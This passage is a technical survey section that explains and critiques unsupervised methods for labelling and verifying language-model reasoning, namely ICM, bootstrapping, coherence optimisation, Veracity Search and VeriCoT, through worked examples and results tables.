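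3. Repair any contradictions this creates.
4. Keep the new labels if they raise $U$. If they change it by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep them with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The "temperature" $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search accepts a drop of 5 in the score about 61% of the time when $T$ is 10, but less than 1% of the time when $T$ is 1. This lets the search escape from poor labels early on and makes it stricter later.

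To repair a contradiction between two examples, ICM lists every combination of labels for them that obeys the rules and chooses the one with the highest $U$. In one GSM8K problem, Arnel has ten equal boxes of pencils, gives eight pencils to each of five friends, and keeps ten. How many were in each box? One solution adds 40 and 10, divides by ten boxes, and gets 5. Suppose another leaves out the ten pencils Arnel kept and gets 4. Given the labels on all the other problems, the model assigns "True" a probability of 0.8 for the first solution and 0.6 for the second. For simplicity, assume that neither label affects the probability of any other label.

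| Solution with 5 | Solution with 4 | Sum of log probabilities | Allowed by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | −0.73 | No |
| True | False | −1.14 | Yes |
| False | True | −2.12 | Yes |
| False | False | −2.53 | Yes |

Without the rule, both solutions would count as true. The repair picks the best allowed combination, which accepts 5 and rejects 4. It would do the same if the search had already marked the wrong solution true, because it reconsiders both labels. If the two probabilities were swapped, the wrong solution would be kept, as Sydney was when it had the higher weight. But the probabilities depend on the labels of the other problems, so correcting mistakes there can change which solution is accepted.

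### Labels that satisfy the rules but are useless

Labelling every GSM8K solution "False" wouldn't break any of the rules, so the rules alone can't produce useful labels. Mutual predictability alone has the same problem, because after seeing a hundred examples labelled "False", the model will be almost certain that the next label is "False" too.

Whether the combination avoids this depends on the consistency rule. In Alpaca, a set of paired responses to user requests, the model judges both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Exactly one of these should be true, so giving every comparison the same label creates a contradiction in each pair. But the GSM8K rule still allows every claim to be labelled "False", although it excludes labelling them all "True". Labelling everything "False" is highly predictable, so it would probably score higher than the correct labels. The search presumably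 keeps ICM away from this solution, because it starts from a mixture of labels and changes only a few at a time. Pres and colleagues recommend preventing such trivial solutions by combining consistency objectives with a loss on ground-truth data, but ICM has no such data.

When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, ICM almost always gave every Alpaca comparison the same label. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this rarely happened and accuracy was only moderately lower. In general, the best runs without the rules were often as good as the best runs with them, but the results varied more. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability contributes most to the method's success.

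### Training on the model's own labels

The main experiments used pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other two tasks. After ICM had labelled the training examples, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on those labels and tested it on new examples. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
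|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human annotators | – | – | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Contrast-consistent search (a probe, no fine-tuning) | 67.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 |

ICM came within about a point of correct labels on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, it beat labels from human annotators, but each of those labels came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four people.

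People are sometimes poor at the task. When asked which of two blog posts a man had written, annotators were right about 60% of the time. Llama was right 79.7% of the time when its prompt contained examples labelled by ICM, and 80.5% of the time with correctly labelled examples.

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. The reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. ICM can't add an ability that the model lacks, and on two difficult test sets most of the reward models were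 close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

The labels can be useful for training without being perfect. When the researchers replaced ICM's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the results were clearly worse. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, which used ICM to infer how people in different countries and political groups would answer survey questions. A model given ICM-labelled examples in its prompt predicted the most common answer in each country 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the labels were correct. Equally accurate but less coherent labels lowered accuracy by about eight points, to the level of a model given no examples.

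Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels. A likely explanation is that ICM's errors are mostly ones the model would make anyway, so training on them changes little, while random errors obscure the pattern. If so, good results after training don't show that the labels were especially accurate.

### Simpler methods and problems with the tests

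Shrivastava and colleagues investigated which parts of ICM matter. Putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between a model with no examples and one with many correctly labelled examples. Much of the improvement on these tasks therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like. On GSM8K, the model scored about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones.

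They then tried bootstrapping, in which the model's predictions from one round become the examples in the next round's prompt. After each round, they enforced the logical rules. On GSM8K, this meant marking the highest-scoring solution to each question true, along with any others that had the same answer, and marking the rest false. If no solution scored above zero, they marked all of them false. Fine-tuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on correct labels.

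Bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability, but it doesn't maximise it directly. On GSM8K and Alpaca, even fine-tuning on the model's first guesses worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, once the rules had removed the contradictions. The rules therefore seem more useful than Wen and colleagues' ablation suggested, at least when nothing else in the method can replace them.

The rule for TruthfulQA leaked information from the answer key. In practice, it required two answers to the same question to have the same label if they had the same label in the answer key, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. The options London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the rule requires all four to have the same label. If the model knows that London hosts a government, it can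 label the other three correctly without knowing anything about them. But accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the rule, so this leak can't explain most of the result.

Some researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Someone without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the search. However, one of Wen's co-authors had replicated the original findings with separate code, and Mahbub and colleagues got good results by running the search from eight random starts and keeping the highest-scoring labels.

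ICM is also slow, because each step recomputes the predictability of every label so far. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four H200 chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes.

ICM's labels may work nearly as well as correct labels only when the training set is small. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by around 10 points. The methods without labels improved less, and most didn't improve at all or collapsed to nearly 50%. They suggest that training on the larger set added something new to the model instead of only drawing out what was already there. They did not test ICM at this size.

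### Patterns that stand out more than truth

ICM can only find a concept that is salient to the model, meaning one that the model readily uses to make sense of the examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems and labeled a poem as better if it mentioned the sun. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't involve the sun.

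A more worrying possibility is that the model finds a different concept that also fits the rules. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. They added a sentence to each prompt saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation, presumably less salient, usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

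Canavan and colleagues did not run ICM. They used bootstrapping instead, which takes less compute and has similar accuracy. ICM's objective does not prevent labels from following the professor instead of the truth. Labels that always follow the professor never mark two different answers true, and they are easy to predict from one another, so they can satisfy the objective as well as correct labels do. Contrast-consistent search has the same weakness because it can learn any yes-or-no feature.

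Changing the question to ask whether political statements were factually correct didn't help much either. Canavan and colleagues found that almost all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about political value judgments, which have no correct answer, as they were about maths.

Mahbub and colleagues found a case where more coherent labels were less accurate. ICM did badly at predicting survey answers from Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. The researchers supplied correct labels for the four questions per country where ICM was least certain, then ran the search again with those labels fixed. Accuracy rose for all three countries, including by 33 points to 70% for Nigeria, while the coherence scores fell. They attribute the original errors to gaps in the training data, but that seems unlikely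 for Britain.

Adding a model's own labels to correct ones can also make training worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared several ways of choosing which problems to have annotated for reinforcement learning. Four worked better when the model trained only on the annotated problems than when it also trained on problems it had labelled itself. The paper's own method benefited from self-labelled problems, but it used only those whose labels were likely to be right.

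### Self-improvement as coherence optimisation

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why a model can improve without outside feedback. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi(y) = \sum_n \log_2 P(y_n \mid x_n, \text{ the earlier examples and answers})$$

Mutual predictability conditions each answer on all the others, while coherence conditions it only on the earlier ones. If the order of the answers makes no difference, which is only approximately true of language models, coherence equals the log of the probability that the model assigns to the whole set.

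In an example adapted from the paper, 1% of people put mayonnaise on their burgers, and exactly the same people put it on their fries. Each answer is certain given the other, so "mayonnaise on both" has a perfect mutual predictability of 0, however rare it is. Its coherence is only $\log_2 0.01$, or about −6.6. Mutual predictability can therefore be high for a strange set of beliefs that support each other, whereas coherence also depends on how likely the set was to begin with.

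Qiu and colleagues prove that coherence limits how misleading a test on a few known answers can be. Suppose $N$ randomly chosen questions have known answers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a set's accuracy on all questions differs from its accuracy on those $N$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi(y) + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

For a coherence of −100 and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 32 percentage points with 1,000 known answers and 10 points with 10,000.

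A second theorem concerns which model should measure the coherence. It covers methods that balance accuracy on the known answers against a penalty for sets of answers that the model finds improbable. The theorem gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy, which is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that produced the data, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This minimum concerns only very unlucky outcomes, and the method with the highest minimum may not work best in practice. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and have not directly compared coherence with other penalties.

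Both theorems also need known answers, which ICM doesn't have. The paper conjectures that a model already trained on labelled data retains information from that data. Maximising coherence alone would then be roughly equivalent to balancing coherence against accuracy on the labelled data, provided the number of unlabelled questions is suitable. The argument relies on two approximations that the paper doesn't prove.

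The theory therefore depends on the pretrained model already approximating the process that produced the data well. Specifically, the correct answers must be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. If they aren't, the theory gives no useful guarantee, and the method may select answers that are coherent but false. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model's knowledge makes most false sets incoherent. But a model pretrained on people's writing also learns their mistakes. Where most writers share a misconception, the false answers could be more coherent than the correct ones.

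Qiu and colleagues' experiments are small, and the results are mixed. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds of revising its answers in light of one another. Accuracy averaged 45.9% in the best round of each run, but identifying that round requires knowing the correct answers. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 science questions and 4 emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job. The science answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. Asked how photosynthesis works, the model eventually wrote of "the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". They describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and they measured only the style of the answers.

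## Veracity Search, which marks each step true or false

Veracity Search marks every step of a single chain of thought as true or false, whereas LOVER and ICM judge whole solutions. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* to find errors without paying people to label the steps. It needs the correct final answer to the question, and it looks for the marks that, together with this answer, have the highest probability under the model.

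### Working back from the answer

Suppose a question $x$ has the correct answer $y^*$, and a chain $z$ has $N$ steps. Each step gets a latent (unobserved) variable, which is 1 if the step is true and 0 if it is false. A marking $v$ is a list of all $N$ values. The language model reads the question, the steps, the marks and the answer, in that order. Let $\pi(v)$ be the prior, the probability the model gives to the marking before it sees the answer. Let $\ell(v)$ be the probability it gives to the correct answer after reading the steps with those marks. The posterior, the probability of the marking once the answer is known, is then

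$$P(v \mid x, z, y^*) = \frac{\pi(v)\,\ell(v)}{\sum_{u} \pi(u)\,\ell(u)}$$

where the sum runs over all $2^N$ possible markings $u$.

For example, a baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 10 rolls. A model writes "3 × 12 = 36" and then "36 − 10 = 24". The correct answer is 26. Suppose the model's probabilities are as follows:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Prior | Chance of the answer 26 | Product | Posterior |
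|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| True | False | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| False | True | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| False | False | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The products add up to 0.25, and dividing each one by this sum gives the posterior. Under the prior alone, the most probable marking has both steps true. But the answer 26 is unlikely if both steps are right, so the second marking, which is the correct one, is now the most probable at 0.56.

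The result depends on having the right answer. If someone supplied 24 by mistake, and the model gave it probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 under the four markings, "both true" would have a posterior probability of 0.78. Veracity Search therefore can't check the reasoning on a question that nobody has answered yet, while LOVER and ICM at least try to.

### The greedy start and the one-bit search

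A chain of 20 steps has about a million possible markings, too many to score one by one. But the denominator is the same for all of them, so the search can compare markings using only the numerator, $R(v)$.

The search first chooses a starting set of marks greedily, going through the steps in order. At each step it tries both marks, leaves out the later steps, and keeps the mark with the higher joint probability with the correct answer. If the model's score for step 1 alone equalled the sum of the matching products, "true" would get 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19 and "false" would get 0.06. The search would mark step 1 true, then mark step 2 false because 0.14 is higher than 0.05. In this example, the starting marks are already the best ones. In longer chains, a mark chosen early may turn out to be wrong once the later steps are included.

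The search then tries to improve the marking by changing one mark at a time:

1. Pick a step at random and flip its mark, which gives a new marking $v'$.
2. Accept the new marking with probability $\min\{1, [R(v')/R(v)]^{1/T}\}$, and otherwise keep the old one.
3. Lower the temperature $T$ a little and repeat.

This is the Metropolis algorithm with simulated annealing, and ICM's search works similarly. Changing "both true" to the correct marking raises $R$, so the search always accepts that change. It accepts the reverse change 60% of the time at a temperature of 2, 36% at 1, and almost never at 0.1. Kim and colleagues ran 200 iterations per chain.

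That is more than many of their chains needed, because a seven-step chain has only 128 markings and scoring all of them would have taken less work than the search. For chains this short, the result depends on whether $R$ favours accurate markings. Kim and colleagues checked this by scoring all 128 markings for 100 problems from each of two datasets. The correlation between a marking's score and the share of its marks that were correct was between 0.56 and 0.79, depending on the model and dataset. A higher score therefore usually means a more accurate marking, although the highest-scoring marking can still be wrong.

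### Links between steps without written rules

Veracity Search links steps only through the model's learned probabilities, since each mark can affect the probabilities of the later marks and of the answer. It has no rule that one step contradicts or implies another.

Veracity Search avoids some of the problems of the solver methods. REFLEX often failed because its graph was missing an important rule, and much of Maieutic Prompting's accuracy came from a separate entailment model. Veracity Search needs neither a graph of rules nor an entailment model, and it can use connections that are too weak or vague to state as a rule. It is also easy to extend. When Kim and colleagues added a third mark, "unrelated", and inserted irrelevant facts into the chains, the search still marked 91% of the steps correctly.

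The disadvantage is that the marks can be inconsistent. One of the paper's examples comes from ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. The puzzle states that numpuses are not wooden, and the search was given the correct answer, that Max is not wooden. It still marked both "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden" as true. A solver with a hard rule against accepting both a claim and its negation could not have accepted these marks together with the puzzle and its answer. A solver can also list the rules that a rejected claim breaks, while Veracity Search gives no reason for marking a step false.

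A later method learns the links but gives them an explicit form. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, treat the chain as either valid or invalid after each step. Step $t$ has a "break" probability $\alpha_t$ of making a valid chain invalid and a "repair" probability $\beta_t$ of making an invalid chain valid again. The probability that the chain is valid after step $t$ is then

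$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

If the chain is valid with probability 0.9, and the next step has a break probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.1, the chain is valid after that step with probability 0.73. Because each probability depends on the one before, a label on the final answer helps train the estimates for earlier steps. But Gan and colleagues also used human labels for individual steps, which Veracity Search was designed to avoid.

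### Training a model to mark steps without the answer

The second stage, Amortized Veracity Inference (AVI), trains a model to predict the marks the search found. "Amortized" means that the searching is done once, during training. Kim and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 ProntoQA problems with known answers, then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the resulting marks. The prompt gave the answer as "Unknown", so the models had to learn to mark the steps without knowing the answer.

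All the training chains had four hops. A hop is one application of a rule and usually takes more than one step. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model marked about 96% of the steps correctly on chains of three and five hops, compared with about 66% when Kim and colleagues prompted the original model to mark the steps.

Like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on GSM8K, AVI still needs correct answers for its training questions. ProntoQA is also a favourable test, because each puzzle states all the facts and rules its solution needs, so a careful reader could check every step against the puzzle without knowing the answer.

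### Results on inserted errors

For the main tests, Kim and colleagues started with correct chains and inserted errors. In ProntoQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, they negated each step with a probability of one half. In GSM8K, they changed numbers by one, doubled them or halved them until half the steps were wrong. The original chains for GSM8K and CommonsenseQA came from GPT-4.1, and the researchers assumed these chains had no errors.

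The baselines also received the correct answer, but before the steps, and then had to write the marks. One baseline wrote all the marks at once, another wrote them one by one, a third reasoned first, and the last took a majority vote over 50 attempts. If a language model's probabilities were perfectly coherent, the order of the answer and the marks wouldn't matter, but in practice it does. These are the shares of steps marked correctly, over 1,000 chains per dataset:

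| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, best baseline | Qwen3-8B, Veracity Search | Llama-8B, best baseline | Llama-8B, Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 0.692 | 0.945 | 0.536 | 0.964 |
| GSM8K | 0.695 | 0.751 | 0.568 | 0.646 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.590 | 0.931 | 0.535 | 0.903 |

The gains are much smaller on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues point out that finding that a yes-or-no statement is false also reveals the true one, while finding that a number is wrong doesn't reveal the right number. The model would have to redo the calculation to judge the steps that follow.

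The baselines are suspiciously weak. With Llama-8B on CommonsenseQA, none of the four scored much above 0.5, which is about what marking every step true would score. Some of the inserted errors are obvious, such as "Option B is not 'salad'" when the question lists salad as option B. The prompts printed in the paper's appendix also show uncorrupted steps but label some of them false. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but if the experiments used the same prompts, the comparison is unreliable.

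Kim and colleagues also tested whether the marks help a model reach the right answer. They gave it a corrupted ProntoQA chain, negated every step that AVI had marked false, and asked for the answer. Kim and colleagues give these accuracies for Qwen3-8B, with 100 problems per length:

| Chain | No correction | Ordinary self-correction | Correction with AVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hops | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
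| Four hops | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Five hops | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

The puzzles are true-or-false, so guessing would score about 0.5. "Ordinary self-correction" negates the steps that the model marks false when simply prompted, and on the longer chains it did more harm than good. The gains from AVI are large, but the test suits the method very well because the researchers created the errors by negating steps. Negating those steps again restores the original proof, but a model's own mistakes can rarely be fixed so simply.

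### Why inserted errors are easier to find

One GSM8K problem in the paper is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4, and sells the rest for $2 each. The correct chain goes from 16 eggs to 13 to 9 and ends with $18. The corrupted chain goes from 17 to 12 to 10 to 9 but also ends with $18. The numbers in the corrupted chain don't follow from one another, so a model can detect many of the errors by comparing neighbouring steps.

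If a model had misread 16 as 17 on its own, it would probably have continued with 14, 10 and $20. Each later step would follow from the one before, so it isn't clear whether to call those steps false. For this reason, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark only the earliest error in each of the 3,400 solutions in *ProcessBench*.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe how a mistake may look plausible until a later step exposes it. A verifier that checks each step only against the previous ones may blame the wrong step. Veracity Search partly avoids this problem because the model reads the whole chain before it scores a complete marking, and only the greedy start leaves out the later steps.

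Success with inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on chains that contained an inserted error, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the corrected step. On small Sudoku puzzles, the Qwen2.5 model recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the errors made by a copy of the same base model trained on clean chains. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the share fell from 83% to 20%. The smallest drop was from 100% to 78%.

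The program that inserted errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural multiplication errors, so the inserted errors were not unrealistic in themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models failed because natural errors depend on their context. This is a bigger worry for AVI, which also learns from examples of errors, than for Veracity Search, which involves no training and is given the correct answer.

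*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found a similar difference in database queries. Checks that relied on a model's judgment withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the full score withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The full score also withheld about a third or more of the unchanged correct answers, so it was not very good at telling the model's own errors from correct answers.

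### Results on natural errors

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller test on chains that Qwen3-4B wrote itself, and treated GPT-4.1's judgments as the correct marks. "Prompted marks" are marks the model writes all at once after seeing the answer.

| Measure | Dataset | Prompted marks | Veracity Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps marked correctly | ProntoQA | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Steps marked correctly | CommonsenseQA | 0.59 | 0.86 |
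| Chains marked without a mistake | ProntoQA | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Chains marked without a mistake | CommonsenseQA | 0.00 | 0.59 |

These results are encouraging, since the search did nearly as well as on inserted errors. But the paper doesn't report how many of the natural steps were false. If 90% were true, marking every step true would score 0.90. The test also left out GSM8K, where the search had done worst, and GPT-4.1 can make mistakes.

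The baseline's zeros are also strange. The CommonsenseQA chains printed in the paper have five steps, and labeling each step by coin toss would get all five right about 3% of the time. A baseline that gets essentially none of 1,000 chains right is probably making some systematic mistake, such as always marking at least one step false. The search's lead over it may therefore be weak evidence of how the search compares with a well-prompted model.

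Older models had difficulty locating errors, even when given a reference solution, which provides more help than a final answer alone. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave GPT-4o wrong solutions to school-level problems and asked for the first wrong step. It identified that step correctly 54% of the time without a reference solution and 64% of the time with one.

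Newer models seem to be much better at this. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6-Astra located errors in wrong solutions without seeing the reference answer. A second model, GPT-6.1-sol, checked 48 of the reported errors and confirmed 42. This check can't reveal errors that GPT-6-Astra missed, and both models come from OpenAI, so they may miss or misjudge some of the same things. Still, asking a current model to find the errors is a much stronger baseline than the ones used by Kim and colleagues, who tested Veracity Search only on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

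### When the answer is little help

The correct answer is evidence about a step only if marking the step false changes the probability the model assigns to that answer. Suppose the prior probability that a step is true is 0.9, and the model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.6 whether the step is marked true or false. The posterior is then also 0.9, so the search only reproduces the model's initial estimate.

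The final answer may provide little information about many of the steps in a long chain of reasoning. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, 2025) changed the numbers in individual steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its final answer moved. On MATH, over 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, an open model, had almost no effect. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, and that the remaining steps don't change its probability. Neither study marked steps as false, so this evidence is indirect.

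The answer can also be misleading. If the chain about the baker had said "3 × 12 = 38" and then "38 − 10 = 26", both steps would be wrong but the final answer would be right. Marking both steps true would make 26 very likely, so the answer would support the wrong marks. Zheng and colleagues found errors in only 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the correct answer, but in 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from models released in 2024 or earlier, and newer models may make fewer such errors. If the pattern still holds, the answer is least reliable as evidence on hard problems, where people would also find the steps hardest to check.

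### Using the marks to rewrite natural chains

Kim and colleagues trained another version of AVI on 10,000 chains that Qwen3-4B had written itself, again using the correct answers to find the marks. On ProntoQA, they negated the steps that AVI marked false and had the model answer again. On CommonsenseQA, negation often isn't a sensible repair, so the model rewrote the chain with the marks as feedback, following an existing method called Self-Refine. These are the accuracies on 1,000 questions each:

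| Dataset | Original chain | Changed using prompted marks | Changed using AVI's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.756 |

AVI's marks gained 1.8 points on ProntoQA and 1.5 on CommonsenseQA, compared with 20 to 33 points when the 8-billion-parameter version of the same model family corrected inserted errors. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that finding errors is not the only bottleneck, because the model also has to replace a wrong step with a right one. On CommonsenseQA, AVI's advantage over the prompted marks was only 0.7 points, or about seven questions. The paper doesn't compare AVI with other uses of the same 10,000 correct answers, such as fine-tuning the model on its own chains that reached them.

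## VeriCoT, which translates steps into formal logic

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each reasoning step into a logical formula. A solver then checks whether the step follows from the source text, common sense and earlier steps. Unlike Veracity Search, this method makes the logical links between steps explicit and doesn't need the correct answer to the question.

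The solver is very reliable, but it checks only the formulas. A language model still chooses the formulas and the premises, and most of VeriCoT's weaknesses come from those choices.

### Follows, contradicts or neither

VeriCoT uses first-order logic, which can express general statements such as "every child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies". For each step in the chain, in order, the language model writes a formula $F$, reusing the terms it defined for earlier steps. If it needs a new term, such as "age", it defines one and tries again, up to three times. Steps that it still can't express count as untranslatable.

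Let $K$ be the set of premises and steps that VeriCoT has already accepted. The solver, a program called Z3 that can also handle arithmetic, checks two things:

- Can everything in $K$ be true together with $F$? If not, the step contradicts what came before.
- Can everything in $K$ be true together with "not $F$"? If not, the step follows from $K$.

If both are possible, $K$ neither proves nor contradicts the step. The language model then looks for premises that would support the step in the question, the source text or common sense. VeriCoT translates these premises too, discards any that contradict $K$, and has the solver check again whether the step follows. If it still doesn't, VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded". A chain passes only if every step follows.

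### Charlie's age

In the paper's main example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. According to the source text, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The chain of thought contains the facts about Charlie, followed by the claims that he is at most 18, that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, and that Charlie therefore qualifies.

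The claim about his age doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, so the language model supplies a premise from common sense:

$$\forall x, y: \ \text{age}(x, y) \le y - \text{birthYear}(x)$$

For Charlie in 2023, this gives an age of at most 18, and the step now follows. The next step also follows, because anyone who is at most 18 is under 21.

Now suppose the chain had included the claim that Charlie is at most 15. It would still reach the right answer, so checking only the answer would miss the mistake. The step would be ungrounded, because the premise that Charlie is at most 18 neither implies nor contradicts the claim. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction, but that would also require a lower limit, such as the premise that Charlie is at least 17. The chain fails whether the step is ungrounded or contradictory, unless the language model supplies a bad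 premise that makes the step follow.

In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) describe a real chain of reasoning about a logic puzzle with imaginary animals. The chain correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit, but one step falsely claimed that no animal eats another except the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT labelled this step ungrounded, but it actually contradicts the puzzle, which states that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT missed the contradiction because it translates only the parts of the source that the language model picks out as premises. For the same reason, the solver can fail to detect that a common-sense premise contradicts an untranslated part of the source.

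VeriCoT found a contradiction in a biomedical chain of reasoning about channels in cell membranes. In the chain, the size limit for molecules passing through the channels was 1,000 daltons, and the language model had added the premise that large drug molecules weigh more than that. The chain's conclusion was nevertheless that these drugs can pass through.

### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model far behind current ones. The tests were 400 puzzles from ProofWriter, which includes the one about the mouse, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, and 367 questions about US tax law from SARA, a part of the LegalBench benchmark. These are the results in per cent, with the last column calculated from the others:

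| Test set | Chains that pass | Accuracy, all chains | Accuracy, passing chains | Accuracy, failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 75.8 | 94.1 | 61 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 81.4 | 84.3 | 80 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 80.0 | 87.0 | 79 |

The paper calls passing a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is clearly true on ProofWriter, where the facts and rules are short sentences that are already close to formulas. On the other two sets, only about 86 and 56 chains passed, and they gave roughly three and four more correct answers than expected at the average rate, which could easily be chance. A failure on these sets is hardly evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five of the failing chains had the right one. Some of those chains may have contained mistaken steps, but final-answer accuracy can't show how many.

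When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for premises, the share of chains that passed fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. Nearly all the chains that passed with the search on therefore depended on premises supplied by the language model.

### What still depends on the language model

If a chain passes, the solver has shown that its last formula $F_n$ follows from the premises $P_1, \ldots, P_k$:

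$$P_1 \wedge P_2 \wedge \cdots \wedge P_k \models F_n$$

In other words, if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. For the answer to be right, the premises also have to be true and the formulas have to mean the same as the sentences they translate, but the solver can't check either of these.

Suppose Charlie was born in December 2005, and the question is whether he was old enough to vote in June 2023, with a voting age of 18. The chain's answer is that he was 18 and could vote, and the language model supports this with the premise "a person's age is the current year minus their year of birth". The solver computes 2023 − 2005 = 18, every step follows, and the chain passes. But Charlie was still 17 in June. The solver does not reject the premise because it contradicts nothing in $K$, and it sounds like common sense.

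To catch bad premises, VeriCoT can ask a language model to judge them. The judge found that 87% to 96% of the premises attributed to the source came from it, depending on the test set, and that 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises were acceptable. A chain often needs several premises, so even a small error rate matters. If one premise in ten were bad and errors were independent, about a third of chains with four premises would rest on at least one bad premise. The real error rate could be higher or lower, since the judge is also a language model and may accept the same plausible falsehoods as the model that supplied the premises.

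Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the translations can also be wrong, but their main results don't include an error rate for them. Proof checkers for mathematics largely avoid this problem because the premises and every step are already in a formal language. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepts an AI's proof about quantum computing that he hasn't yet understood, because the proof checker Lean has certified it and other experts have understood it.

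### Rewriting failed chains and training on passing ones

When a chain failed, Feng and colleagues showed the language model the solver's findings and had it revise the chain. These are the results in per cent:

| Test set | Pass, before | Pass, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 60.1 | 75.8 | 74.1 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 33.4 | 81.4 | 82.0 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 25.2 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

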